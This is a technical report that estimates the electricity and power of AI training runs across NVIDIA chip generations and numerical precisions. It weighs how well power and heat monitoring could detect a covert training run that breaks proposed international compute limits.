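# Energy per training operation across AI chip generations, and the power signature of a covert training run

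## Training compute, electricity and power: the quantities that link them

Training a large AI model is one long calculation on specialised chips, commonly graphics processing units (GPUs), and nearly all the electricity they draw leaves the building as heat. Researchers have proposed international agreements that would cap the size of these calculations, mostly out of concern that more capable systems could escape human control. Enforcing a cap requires a way to detect a state or company that secretly breaks it, and electricity and heat offer one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which five include monitoring power consumption and six include satellite surveillance.

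Each new generation of chip does more arithmetic per joule, so a training run of a given size needs less electricity as the hardware improves. Whether this makes a hidden run harder to find depends on the size of the run, the electricity each operation takes, and how long the run lasts.

### From operations to joules

The size of a training run is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it takes, where each operation is a single addition or multiplication. Recent frontier models, the most capable that developers can build, take around 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Ostrovsky (2026) calculates in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that if everyone on Earth did one operation per second, this would take about 400 million years. A chip's speed is the number of operations it does per second, written FLOP/s.

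Developers do this arithmetic on accelerators, which are chips built for AI. Nvidia's H100 is the usual reference chip. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty with commentary, puts the H100's peak speed at 990 trillion FLOP/s and uses that speed as a unit, the H100-equivalent. A site of 1,000 H100-equivalents has the peak speed of 1,000 H100s, whatever chips it contains.

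That rating is for 16-bit numbers. The number of bits per number is called the precision. Recent chips can also compute in 8-bit and 4-bit formats (FP8 and FP4, compared with FP16 or BF16 for 16 bits), which are faster and use less energy per operation. Scher and colleagues count an 8-bit operation as a full operation, so a developer who moves from 16 bits to 8 can't perform more operations under their cap, but uses less electricity for each one.

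A chip's thermal design power (TDP) is its maker's rating for maximum sustained power, which is 700 watts for the H100. Dividing this by the H100's peak speed of 990 trillion FLOP/s gives 0.71 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per FLOP. This is the energy per FLOP at peak speed. Real runs use more because chips sit idle part of the time while data arrive from memory or other chips. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak speed that goes into operations the training run needs, and 40 percent is a workable assumption. Other processors, memory, network switches and cooling also draw power. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the facility's total power divided by the power of its computing equipment. At a PUE of 1.2, every 100 watts of computing comes with 20 watts of cooling and conversion losses.

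The realised energy per FLOP is the energy metered at the computing equipment divided by the operations that the training needed. Outsiders seldom have the meter readings, so they estimate the figure from its components. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development, did this for Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch started with 246 million H100-hours at 700 watts, then multiplied by 2.03 for the other hardware, by 1.2 for PUE, and by about 0.75, the typical ratio of average to peak power draw in training. The result is 310 gigawatt-hours. Dividing that by the run's roughly 5×10²⁶ FLOP gives 2.2 picojoules per FLOP for the whole facility, or 1.9 before the PUE factor.

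Both inputs are uncertain. Epoch inferred the chip-hours from vague public statements by xAI. Together with the FLOP estimate, they imply an MFU of about 57 percent in 16-bit arithmetic. That looks high, so either some of the run used 8-bit numbers or one of the estimates is wrong.

### Two identities and an example

Two identities connect all of this:

energy = compute × realised joules per FLOP × facility overhead

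average power = energy ÷ duration

With Epoch's factors and an MFU of 40 percent, the computing equipment for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s uses 0.71 × 2.03 × 0.75 ÷ 0.4, or 2.7 picojoules per FLOP, which comes to about 750 megawatt-hours. Facility overhead, at a PUE of 1.2, raises the total to 900. A 30-day run would need about 970 chips and average 1.25 megawatts, while a 90-day run would need about 325 chips and average 0.4 megawatts. These calculated estimates depend on the assumptions. At the 57 percent MFU implied for Grok 4, the total would be nearer 630 megawatt-hours.

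If a newer chip halves the joules per FLOP, the energy falls to 450 megawatt-hours, but the power depends on how long the run takes. The operator can train for the same 30 days at about 0.6 megawatts, or finish in 15 days at the original 1.25 megawatts.

### Who sees energy and who sees power

Energy, in megawatt-hours, adds up over the whole run, while power, in megawatts, is the rate of energy use at one moment. Apart from bills and fuel deliveries, most of what an outsider can observe depends on power. A billing meter records energy over a month or a quarter, but grid engineers monitor power from minute to minute, and the size and time pattern of the load in their data are the site's grid signature. The thermal signature consists of the site's waste heat and the equipment that removes it. A thermal camera on a satellite detects the heat given off at the time of the pass, which closely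 follows power. Ordinary photographs show the cooling equipment, which designers size for the highest load the site will carry.

Satellites and power records also differ in access. A satellite needs no permission from the state it observes, but Koopmanschap and Barten hold that power records require a utility's cooperation, which limits their use against an unwilling government. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, instead list energy monitoring among the methods a state can use on its own, since it might obtain grid data through espionage.

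Wasil and colleagues also suggest using the first identity in reverse, by measuring the energy that reaches a data centre and converting it into an approximate number of FLOP. They expect such coarse measurements to catch only large violations. The conversion requires a value for joules per FLOP, which depends on hardware and precision that the observer may not know. The 900 megawatt-hours in the example correspond to 10²⁴ FLOP on H100s, but to twice that on chips that are twice as efficient. Electricity also has far more uses than AI chips do, which is one reason *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) bases its verification scheme on an account of chip use instead. Deliberate concealment makes all of these observations less reliable.

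### What a covert run would violate

No treaty limiting training compute is in force, so the rules that a covert run would break exist only in proposals. The draft by Scher and colleagues, which gives the most detailed rules, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need an advance report and written approval from on-site inspectors. A lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP would apply to further training of models that already exist when the treaty takes effect.

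A separate article requires any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, worth around $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility that inspectors can enter. The limit is meant to make a large run on unmonitored chips impractically slow. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need about a week for 10²² FLOP. That holds only at peak speed (7.3 days). At 40 percent MFU, the same run would take 18 days, and a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take five years.

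A covert run, meaning a run above the agreed limit at an undeclared site, breaks both rules. It breaks the chip rule first, because the site is illegal from the day it holds the chips, before any training starts. Baker and colleagues also treat finding hidden data centres as separate from checking what known ones do. Power readings are better suited to finding hidden sites, because they can show that a building draws more power than its stated purpose explains. They are less useful for checking known sites, because total power draw does not show whether the chips are training a new model or answering queries with an old one.

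### The proposed limits beside real runs

Koopmanschap and Barten found numerical limits in four of the eight proposals they reviewed. These are the proposal by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025) and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025). The last two columns below are estimates for a training run on H100s with compute exactly at the ban threshold, using the same assumptions as the example.

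| Proposal | Training banned above | Licence or monitoring above | Electricity at the ban | Average power over 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²² FLOP | 0.9 GWh | 0.4 MW |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | none given | 9 GWh | 4 MW |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 900 GWh | 415 MW |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 900 GWh | 415 MW |

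The limits in the strictest and loosest bans differ by a factor of 1,000, and so does the electricity needed to reach them. Koopmanschap and Barten put the threshold for reliable satellite detection at roughly 10 megawatts. The choice of limit will therefore affect how visible a violation is more than any single generation of chips will.

Miotti and colleagues also cap processing speed, at 10¹⁹ FLOP/s (about 10,000 H100-equivalents), as does Aguirre, at 10²⁰ FLOP/s (about 100,000). If these caps apply to a whole training site, the lower one limits a run long before the cap on total compute does. At 10¹⁹ FLOP/s and 40 percent MFU, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take almost eight years.

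Actual training runs fall on both sides of these caps. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is usually estimated at about 2×10²⁵ FLOP. That is above the caps of Scher and colleagues (10²⁴) and Al Ramiah and colleagues (10²⁵), but well below the other two (10²⁷). Grok 4 used about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, half of the highest cap. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model well known for its economical training, took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP, so their draft would still have banned it. They put the number of models above 10²⁴ FLOP at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, so a ban at that level would forbid something many developers already know how to do. No publicly known run has exceeded 10²⁷ FLOP.

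Developers do not always disclose training compute, so some public figures are estimates. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* separates figures reported by developers from those Epoch AI estimated from hardware, cost or benchmark scores. For its list of models above 10²⁵ FLOP, Epoch AI used model performance when developers had disclosed too little for a direct estimate. Epoch AI's 2026 summary still lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run and reports that frontier training compute has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. That trend implied a run of 2.5×10²⁷ FLOP by mid-2026.

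The hardware for a 10²⁷ FLOP training run exists. According to Epoch, the largest known AI data centre, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle, has the computing power of about 700,000 H100s. At 40 percent MFU, it could pass 10²⁷ FLOP in six weeks. Informal estimates for the largest models of 2026 are around that size, but they are guesses from data-centre capacity, and developers may have used their chips for other work. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* describes GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 as smaller models than Grok 4 and reports heavy spending on experiments to find better training recipes. Ostrovsky notes that such experiments and failed attempts take many times the compute of the final run. A covert project that had to do its own research would therefore use much more electricity than the final run alone.

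### A fixed limit and a moving frontier

For a training run at a fixed compute limit, better chips reduce energy use in proportion to joules per FLOP. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that hardware efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year. Epoch's data on record-size sites imply nearly the same rate. Since August 2024, the computing capacity of the largest single site has doubled every seven months and its power capacity every ten months, so computing capacity per watt has grown by about 43 percent a year. At 40 percent a year, the 900 megawatt-hours in the example would fall to about 460 after two years and 170 after five.

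The total energy of frontier training runs, by contrast, is rising. If compute grows fivefold a year and chips' energy efficiency improves by a factor of 1.4, each year's run needs about 3.6 times as much energy as the last. Epoch estimates that the power draw of frontier runs grows more slowly, doubling every year. Longer runs would explain part of the difference, and lower precision or better utilisation may explain more. Dror Poleg's chart of Epoch's estimates shows the largest run drawing over 100 megawatts on average, about twenty times GPT-3's draw in 2020. A state that tried to keep up with the frontier in secret would need a larger site every year, even with better chips.

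The compute limit may also fall. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year. They would restrict research to slow this progress, and their draft treaty lets its technical body adjust the thresholds. If the limit were lowered threefold each year to match the algorithms, and chips continued to become 1.4 times more energy-efficient each year, the electricity needed for a run at the limit would fall about 4.2-fold a year.

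## Energy per operation at equal precision, from the A100 to Blackwell

Peak energy per FLOP is easy to compare across chip generations because chip makers publish rated power and peak speed. A fair comparison requires the same precision, so the figures here are for BF16, a 16-bit format that all the chips below support.

### Rated power and speed

The A100 dates from 2020, the H100 from 2022 and Blackwell from 2024. The B200 version of Blackwell goes into servers of eight chips. The GB200 module joins two Blackwell chips to a general-purpose processor, and 36 of these modules fill a liquid-cooled rack. Blackwell Ultra is a 2025 revision, and its rack version is the GB300.

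NVIDIA (2021) rates the standard server version of the A100 at 400 watts and 312 trillion FLOP/s. NVIDIA lists the H100 at up to 700 watts and 1,979 trillion FLOP/s, but that speed must be halved, as explained below. The speeds in the Blackwell datasheet (NVIDIA, 2026) must be halved too. The datasheet lists the B200 at up to 1,000 watts and each Blackwell chip in a GB200 at up to 1,200. Blackwell Ultra uses up to 1,400 watts, according to a technical post by NVIDIA. NVIDIA lists the same BF16 speed for the Blackwell Ultra rack and the GB200 rack, 360,000 trillion FLOP/s before halving.

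| Chip | TDP | BF16 speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Picojoules per FLOP | Gain over A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 400 W | 312 | 1.28 | 1.0 |
| H100 | 700 W | 989 | 0.71 | 1.8 |
| B200 | 1,000 W | 2,250 | 0.44 | 2.9 |
| GB200, per Blackwell chip | 1,200 W | 2,500 | 0.48 | 2.7 |
| Blackwell Ultra in GB300 | 1,400 W | 2,500 | 0.56 | 2.3 |

From the A100 to the B200, speed rose 7.2-fold and rated power 2.5-fold, so the energy per operation fell by a factor of 2.9. It is higher again in the GB200, whose Blackwell chips are each 11 percent faster than a B200 but rated for 20 percent more power. If the chips are otherwise the same, each additional operation uses 0.8 picojoules, almost twice the B200's average. Processors normally use more energy per operation at higher clock speeds, which need a higher voltage.

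Blackwell Ultra's extra power brings no extra BF16 speed. NVIDIA instead sped up 4-bit arithmetic, which is 1.5 times as fast as on the original Blackwell, and a step of language-model processing that relies on exponentials. The 1,400-watt rating also covers those uses, so a chip doing only BF16 work may well draw less, and 0.56 picojoules is probably too high. For the version of Blackwell Ultra used in eight-chip servers, the cloud provider Verda lists 1,100 watts, which comes to 0.49 picojoules at the B200's BF16 speed.

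### Sparse figures and other paper gains

Many commonly quoted chip speeds are twice what a training run can use. Since the A100, these chips have supported a feature called structured sparsity. If developers set some of a model's weights to zero in a regular pattern, the chip can skip the multiplications by zero and finish in as little as half the time. NVIDIA counts the skipped work in what it calls an effective rate, which is double the rate for dense arithmetic, where nothing is skipped. According to the A100 datasheet, the feature helps more readily when a finished model answers queries than in training. Large training runs ordinarily use dense arithmetic.

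NVIDIA's datasheets have also changed how they present speed. The A100 datasheet gives the dense speed first, then the sparse speed with an asterisk. For the H100, the headline figure is the sparse speed, and a footnote explains that speeds are half as high without sparsity. The Blackwell datasheet has a similar footnote. Anyone who copies the first BF16 figure from each datasheet gets 312, 1,979 and 4,500 trillion FLOP/s, and would calculate a 5.8-fold improvement in energy efficiency from the A100 to the B200, when the real improvement is 2.9-fold. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced* lists the dense speeds together, at 312, 990 and 2,250 trillion FLOP/s.

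NVIDIA advertises 25 times more performance at the same power for the GB200 rack than for the H100. That is a projection for answering queries in real time with one very large model, and it compares a single GB200 rack with 65 racks of air-cooled H100s. For training, NVIDIA projects that a B200 will be three times as fast as an H100 in a cluster of 32,768 chips. After allowing for the B200's higher TDP, that would cut the energy per operation by a factor of 2.1, compared with 1.6 based on the BF16 ratings. However, the training projection doesn't compare the chips at equal precision, because NVIDIA attributes the speed-up partly to low-precision formats, as well as to faster links between chips.

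Even the dense ratings are less exact than two decimal places suggest. The H100 NVL, a plug-in version of the H100, has a power limit of 350 to 400 watts and a dense BF16 speed of 836 trillion FLOP/s. Its rated energy use is therefore 0.42 to 0.48 picojoules per FLOP, as good as a B200's. The A100 datasheet lists the same 312 trillion FLOP/s for a 250-watt card as for the 400-watt version. Peak speeds assume the chip's boost clock, its highest short-term clock speed, and a card with a low power limit may not be able to hold that speed through weeks of training. Part of the saving is probably real, because slower clocks allow lower voltages. An observer who knows only that a site contains H100s can therefore estimate the energy per operation only to within a factor of about 1.7, even before considering how well the operator uses them.

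### The same comparison for whole servers

A DGX server is NVIDIA's own eight-chip machine, and its rated power covers the general-purpose processors, memory, network cards and fans as well as the accelerators. NVIDIA gives a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts for the DGX A100, and NVIDIA (2026) gives about 14.3 kilowatts for the DGX B200. The commonly used figure for the DGX H100 is 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) gives a reasonably close figure of about 6 megawatts for a site with 5,000 H100s, or 1,200 watts per chip.

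NVIDIA lists the DGX B300, which holds eight Blackwell Ultra chips, at 14.5 kilowatts when the rack supplies direct current and 15.1 kilowatts when the server uses its own power supplies. Exxact, a reseller, lists the same BF16 speed for the DGX B300 as for the DGX B200.

| Server | Maximum power | Power per chip | Picojoules per FLOP | Accelerators' share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DGX A100 | 6.5 kW | 813 W | 2.60 | 49% |
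| DGX H100 | 10.2 kW | 1,275 W | 1.29 | 55% |
| DGX B200 | 14.3 kW | 1,788 W | 0.79 | 56% |
| DGX B300 | 14.5–15.1 kW | 1,813–1,888 W | 0.81–0.84 | 58–61% |

The energy efficiency of servers improved slightly more than that of chips, by a factor of 3.3 from the DGX A100 to the DGX B200. Most of the difference arose between the A100 and the H100, when the power for everything other than the accelerators rose from about 410 to 575 watts per chip but the chips' speed tripled.

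These are maximum ratings, used for sizing electrical circuits, and a server in normal use draws less. They also exclude the switches that connect servers and the building's cooling. Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that GPUs account for about 40 percent of the power used in AI data centres, so a whole facility needs around 2.5 watts for each watt that reaches a GPU.

NVIDIA's server documentation also lists the DGX B300's maximum heat output as 49,476 British thermal units per hour, or 14.5 kilowatts, the same as its power consumption.

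### Where the gain comes from

Energy per operation equals power per transistor divided by arithmetic per transistor. Transistor counts and manufacturing processes from AnandTech's table, combined with the ratings above, show that energy per operation changed in quite different ways in the two generational steps.

| | A100 | H100 | B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing process (TSMC) | 7N | 4N | 4NP |
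| Transistors | 54 billion | 80 billion | 208 billion |
| Trillion BF16 FLOP/s per billion transistors | 5.8 | 12.4 | 10.8 |
| Watts per billion transistors | 7.4 | 8.8 | 4.8 |

The H100 does more than twice as much arithmetic per transistor as the A100 and uses almost a fifth more power per transistor. From the H100 to the B200, arithmetic per transistor fell by 13 percent and power per transistor fell by 45 percent. This breakdown is rough, because the transistor counts include transistors for storage and communication and the power ratings include the memory stacked beside the processor, but it shows that smaller transistors can't be the whole explanation for the drop in energy per operation.

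**Transistors and voltage.** Switching a transistor charges or discharges a small capacitance, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage. Smaller transistors and shorter wires have less capacitance. Lowering the voltage helps more, because a 10 percent reduction saves 19 percent of the energy. Manufacturers lowered the voltage with almost every generation until the mid-2000s. Reductions since then have been small, because transistors designed for very low voltages leak current even when off.

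The H100 uses a newer manufacturing generation than the A100 and packs about 1.5 times as many transistors into each square millimetre. The B200's process is a refinement of the H100's, and much of its growth comes from joining two chips of nearly the maximum printable size into one unit. A second chip adds speed and power in proportion, so it does not by itself reduce the energy per operation. It may help indirectly, since a larger chip can reach a given speed at a lower clock and voltage.

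**Matrix units.** Training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers. In an ordinary processor core, fetching, decoding and scheduling each instruction uses energy, and the instruction may perform only one or a few calculations. NVIDIA's Tensor Cores are circuits that multiply small grids with a single instruction, which spreads that energy over many calculations. Multiplying two 16-by-16 grids, for example, takes 4,096 multiply-and-add steps.

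In BF16, the A100's ordinary cores reach 39 trillion FLOP/s and its Tensor Cores reach 312 trillion. The energy saving per operation is probably smaller than this eightfold difference in speed, because the chip may not draw full power when only the ordinary cores are working.

Later chips made each matrix instruction larger. Each instruction uses 32 threads, or parallel strands of work, in the A100 and 128 in the H100. In Blackwell, two processor blocks can work together on one multiplication. According to conference slides by Tirumala and Wong (2024), each Blackwell processor block does 4,096 BF16 multiply-and-add steps per clock cycle, twice as many as a block in the H100. The B200 is 2.27 times as fast as the H100, so extra blocks and a faster clock account for a factor of only 1.14.

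Fetching a number from the memory stacks beside the processor takes many times as much energy as multiplying it, so a chip saves energy by using each number as many times as possible each time it is fetched. In the 16-by-16 example, the unit reads 512 input numbers and uses each of them 16 times. With 32-by-32 grids, it would use each one 32 times.

The published designs follow this logic. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023) attributes faster matrix arithmetic partly to data compression and the removal of surplus data buffers in the A100. In Blackwell Ultra, each processor block has 256 kilobytes of storage for intermediate results next to its matrix units, and paired blocks share inputs instead of each fetching a copy.

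### What is slowing down

Voltage reductions have contributed little to energy efficiency for two decades, and manufacturing improvements made only a limited contribution to the step from the H100 to the B200. Larger matrix instructions save energy by spreading overhead over more operations, but these gains must also run out. If overhead is half of the energy per operation, spreading it over twice as many operations saves a quarter of the total, but if it is only a tenth, the same change saves 5 percent.

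Memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read its memory, is a further constraint. Epoch AI found that it had doubled about every four years, while computing speed had doubled every 2.3 years. An A100 with 80 gigabytes of memory must perform about 150 operations for every byte it reads to stay at peak speed, and an H100 about 295. The B200 needs about 290, because NVIDIA more than doubled the bandwidth along with the speed. That kept the gap between speed and bandwidth from widening, but moving data faster also takes power.

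Physics limits how far energy per operation can fall. Erasing one bit of information at room temperature takes at least 3×10⁻²¹ joules, a minimum known as Landauer's limit. A BF16 operation on a B200 takes about 150 million times as much. The actual room for improvement is much smaller, since one operation erases many bits and a transistor needs far more than the minimum energy to switch reliably. Leakage and wire resistance will probably keep conventional chips well above Landauer's limit.

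Improvement in rated energy efficiency at 16 bits has slowed somewhat. Efficiency rose by about 38 percent a year between the announcements of the A100 in May 2020 and the H100 in March 2022, then by about 26 percent a year to the B200, announced with Blackwell in March 2024. Blackwell Ultra, a year later, brought no improvement in the ratings. Two steps and a revision are weak evidence for a trend, particularly as NVIDIA has been designing for lower precision.

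### Why the published annual rates differ

Estimates of the yearly improvement range from about 1.3 to 1.6 times, partly because they measure different things.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* that energy efficiency grew by a factor of 1.34 a year, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 1.25 to 1.43. For 57 systems that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up between 2019 and early 2025, they divided peak 16-bit speed by the peak power of the whole facility, including cooling and power conversion. Nearly all of the improvement came from new chips, and more efficient buildings added less than 5 percent a year. Where owners had not reported their power, Pilz and colleagues estimated it from the chips. They assumed that accelerators always use the same share of the hardware's total power, so their method would miss a change in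 that share like the one between the DGX A100 and the DGX H100.

The rate for chips alone is slightly higher. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) covers the leading accelerators at 16 bits, including chips from companies other than NVIDIA. The most efficient of these was Meta's MTIA, at up to 2.1 trillion FLOP/s per watt, or 0.48 picojoules per FLOP. The best available chips can improve faster than the largest installations, whose owners need time to buy and install new hardware. Epoch's 2023 study found that efficiency doubled only every three years, or grew 1.26 times a year, but it measured 32-bit arithmetic without matrix units and so left out one of the main sources of the gain.

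Scher and Thiergart argue that efficiency gains will make small AI sites harder to detect by their power use, citing growth in chip performance per watt by a factor of 1.6 a year. They credit the figure to an undated Epoch AI page and don't state the precision. Pilz and colleagues also report growth by a factor of 1.6 a year, but in speed per chip, and much of that gain came with higher power.

The choice of rate makes a considerable difference over a few years. The last column below applies each rate to the 10²⁴ FLOP run on H100s, which needed about 900 megawatt-hours.

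| Source | Yearly gain | What it measures | Same run after five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 | 1.26 | Chips, 32-bit, no matrix units | 280 MWh |
| Pilz and colleagues | 1.34 | Largest systems with cooling, 16-bit | 210 MWh |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | 1.40 | Leading chips, 16-bit | 170 MWh |
| Scher and Thiergart | 1.6 | Chips, precision not stated | 86 MWh |

NVIDIA announced Blackwell 3.8 years after the A100. Over that time, efficiency would improve 3.1-fold at a rate of 1.34 times a year, 3.6-fold at 1.4 and sixfold at 1.6. NVIDIA's BF16 ratings improved 2.9-fold for chips and 3.3-fold for servers, which fits 1.34 best. The improvement is close to sixfold only if the A100 at 16 bits is compared with the B200 at 8 bits. For a covert run that stays with 16-bit arithmetic, 1.3 to 1.4 times a year is therefore the better assumption.

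## What lower numerical precision saves

At the same rated power, a B200 does four times as many operations per second in 4-bit arithmetic as in 16-bit arithmetic. This is a larger gain in operations per unit of energy than the 2.9-fold gain from the A100 to the B200 at 16 bits. Developers have trained large models with both 8-bit and 4-bit numbers. However, most measured speed-ups from 4-bit training are between 1.1 and 2 times, and the models are slightly worse for the same amount of training data.

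### How the formats store a number

A floating-point number is scientific notation in binary. One bit holds the sign, the exponent bits set the size as a power of two, and the mantissa bits hold the digits. BF16 has 8 exponent bits and 7 mantissa bits, which cover a range from about 10⁻³⁸ to 10³⁸ with two or three significant decimal digits. FP8 has two versions, E4M3 and E5M2. E4M3 has 4 exponent bits and 3 mantissa bits and goes up to 448. E5M2 moves one bit from the mantissa to the exponent, so it has a wider range but less precision.

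FP4 has 2 exponent bits and 1 mantissa bit. Apart from the sign, it can hold only eight values: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6. The numbers inside a model vary far more than that, so the chip divides each block of neighbouring numbers by a shared scaling factor that brings the largest close to 6. It then rounds each result to 4 bits and stores the factor once for the whole block. After multiplying the 4-bit numbers, it multiplies the result by their scaling factors to restore the original scale.

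Blackwell chips support two such schemes. *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), an NVIDIA technical report, compares them. In MXFP4, an open industry format, 32 numbers share an 8-bit factor that must be a power of two. In NVFP4, NVIDIA's format, 16 numbers share a factor in E4M3, and a further 32-bit factor applies to the whole grid of numbers. Including the block factors, MXFP4 takes 4.25 bits per number and NVFP4 takes 4.5.

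Suppose the largest number in a block is 10. Scaling it down to 6 requires dividing by about 1.67. MXFP4 has to divide by 2, which gives 5. FP4 can't represent 5, so rounding gives 4 or 6, which becomes 8 or 12 when scaled back up. NVFP4 can divide by 1.625, and the result after rounding and scaling back up is 9.75, ignoring the grid-wide factor.

### Why fewer bits take less energy

A multiplier circuit multiplies every mantissa bit of one number by every mantissa bit of the other and adds up the results. The mantissa includes a leading 1 that floating-point formats don't store, so BF16 needs 8 × 8 = 64 one-bit products, E4M3 needs 16 and FP4 needs 4. With fewer products, fewer transistors switch, so the multiplication takes less energy.

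Halving the number of bits makes the multiplier four times smaller, but the rest of the operation shrinks less. Tensor Cores add each product to a running total, which needs more bits than the inputs. Blackwell's Tensor Cores, for example, accumulate FP4 products at higher precision and output a 32-bit result. This helps explain why speed only doubles each time the number of bits halves.

The energy needed to move a number is roughly proportional to its length in bits, so fetching a BF16 number takes about 3.6 times as much energy as fetching an NVFP4 number. But some training traffic stays the same. NVIDIA's recipe keeps the main copy of the model's weights in 32-bit format because each training step changes a weight by far too little to register in FP4.

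### Rated energy in FP8 and FP4

NVIDIA lists a board of eight B200s at 144,000 trillion FLOP/s in FP4 and 72,000 trillion in FP8, both with structured sparsity. Halving these figures to remove the sparsity speedup and dividing by eight gives dense speeds of 9,000 and 4,500 trillion FLOP/s per chip, which match those in SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA B200*. The H100 also runs twice as fast in FP8 as in 16-bit formats but doesn't support FP4 arithmetic, and the A100 supports neither FP8 nor FP4. For Blackwell Ultra, NVIDIA lists FP8 at twice the BF16 speed and FP4 at six times the BF16 speed.

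| Chip and format | Dense speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Picojoules per FLOP | Gain over A100 in BF16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, FP8 | 1,979 | 0.35 | 3.6 |
| B200, FP8 | 4,500 | 0.22 | 5.8 |
| B200, FP4 | 9,000 | 0.11 | 11.5 |
| Blackwell Ultra in GB300, FP8 | 5,000 | 0.28 | 4.6 |
| Blackwell Ultra in GB300, FP4 | 15,000 | 0.09 | 13.7 |

Rated energy per operation falls 11.5-fold, from 1.28 picojoules on the A100 in BF16 to 0.11 picojoules on the B200 in FP4. Better hardware at equal precision accounts for a factor of 2.9, and the shorter format for a factor of 4. An operator still needs the new chips to get the factor of 4, because an A100 would have to convert FP4 numbers to a longer format before multiplying them.

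Blackwell Ultra has a higher power rating than the B200 and is more efficient only in FP4. All these figures assume that a chip draws its full rated power in every format, which may not be true.

### Training in FP8

DeepSeek-V3 is the best-known large model trained mostly in FP8. Its training took about 3×10²⁴ FLOP and used 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of words. The model is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for each token. In V3, that is about 37 billion of 671 billion, according to *Reading Between the Dots* (2026).

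According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), most of the heavy matrix multiplication ran in FP8. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) lists what stayed at higher precision: the input and output layers, the attention operations that relate tokens to each other, normalisation, and the choice of experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) explains that Tensor Cores of the H100's generation add up FP8 products with limited precision. DeepSeek's code therefore moved the partial sums to the ordinary cores after every 128 elements and finished the addition there in 32 bits. The rated 0.35 picojoules does not include the energy for this extra work.

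Before the final run, DeepSeek tested its FP8 training method on models of 16 and 230 billion parameters. *DeepSeek* (2025), a survey of the company's work, reports that FP8 and BF16 differed by less than 0.25 percent in loss, the standard measure of how badly a model predicts the next token.

*To FP8 and Back Again* (2024) takes DeepSeek's special code as evidence that earlier FP8 methods were too unstable to be economical, reasoning that DeepSeek would not have needed to write its own code if those methods had worked. However, NVIDIA's 2025 report on NVFP4 describes FP8 training as widely adopted.

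### Training in FP4

With only eight magnitudes, rounding errors are large enough to make training diverge, meaning the loss rises instead of falling. The recipe in *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* combines four countermeasures.

Ordinary rounding turns 2.2 into 2 every time, and over millions of steps the missing 0.2 adds up. Stochastic rounding removes this bias by rounding 2.2 up to 3 one time in five and down to 2 otherwise, so the average stays 2.2. NVIDIA applies it to the gradients, which determine how training adjusts each weight. A random Hadamard transform replaces every 16 numbers with 16 sums and differences of them, which spreads one very large value over the whole group. Scaling the weights in square blocks gives each weight the same rounded value in the forward pass, where the model makes its prediction, and in the backward pass, which calculates the gradients.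 The most sensitive layers stay in BF16.

NVIDIA trained a model with 12 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens this way and trained a copy in FP8 for comparison. The FP4 model's loss was less than 1 percent higher than the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap grew to slightly above 1.5 percent at the end. The two models scored almost the same on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning (62.58 percent for FP4 and 62.62 percent for FP8). The FP4 model did worse in coding, scoring 56.7 percent against 59.5 percent. Leaving out any of the four countermeasures raised the loss.

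*Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) describes a larger NVIDIA model, trained on 25 trillion tokens with the NVFP4 recipe. It is a mixture of experts with about 121 billion parameters, 12.7 billion of them active. By the end of training, 7 percent of the gradient values were exactly zero. NVIDIA traced similar zeros in a smaller model to FP4, which rounds tiny values to zero when BF16 can still represent them. As a check, NVIDIA switched Super to an 8-bit format from 19 to 20.6 trillion tokens. The loss improved but the test scores did not, so NVIDIA kept the 4-bit version.

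*Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports on a still larger model, with 550 billion parameters (55 billion active), trained on 20 trillion tokens. To estimate how much FP4 raised the loss, NVIDIA copied the model at three points in the run and continued training each copy in BF16 for 74 billion tokens. On average, the loss in FP4 was less than 0.4 percent higher than in the BF16 copies. This is weaker evidence than a full comparison run, because 74 billion tokens are under half a percent of the training and a copy may not fully recover from the effects of the earlier FP4 training.

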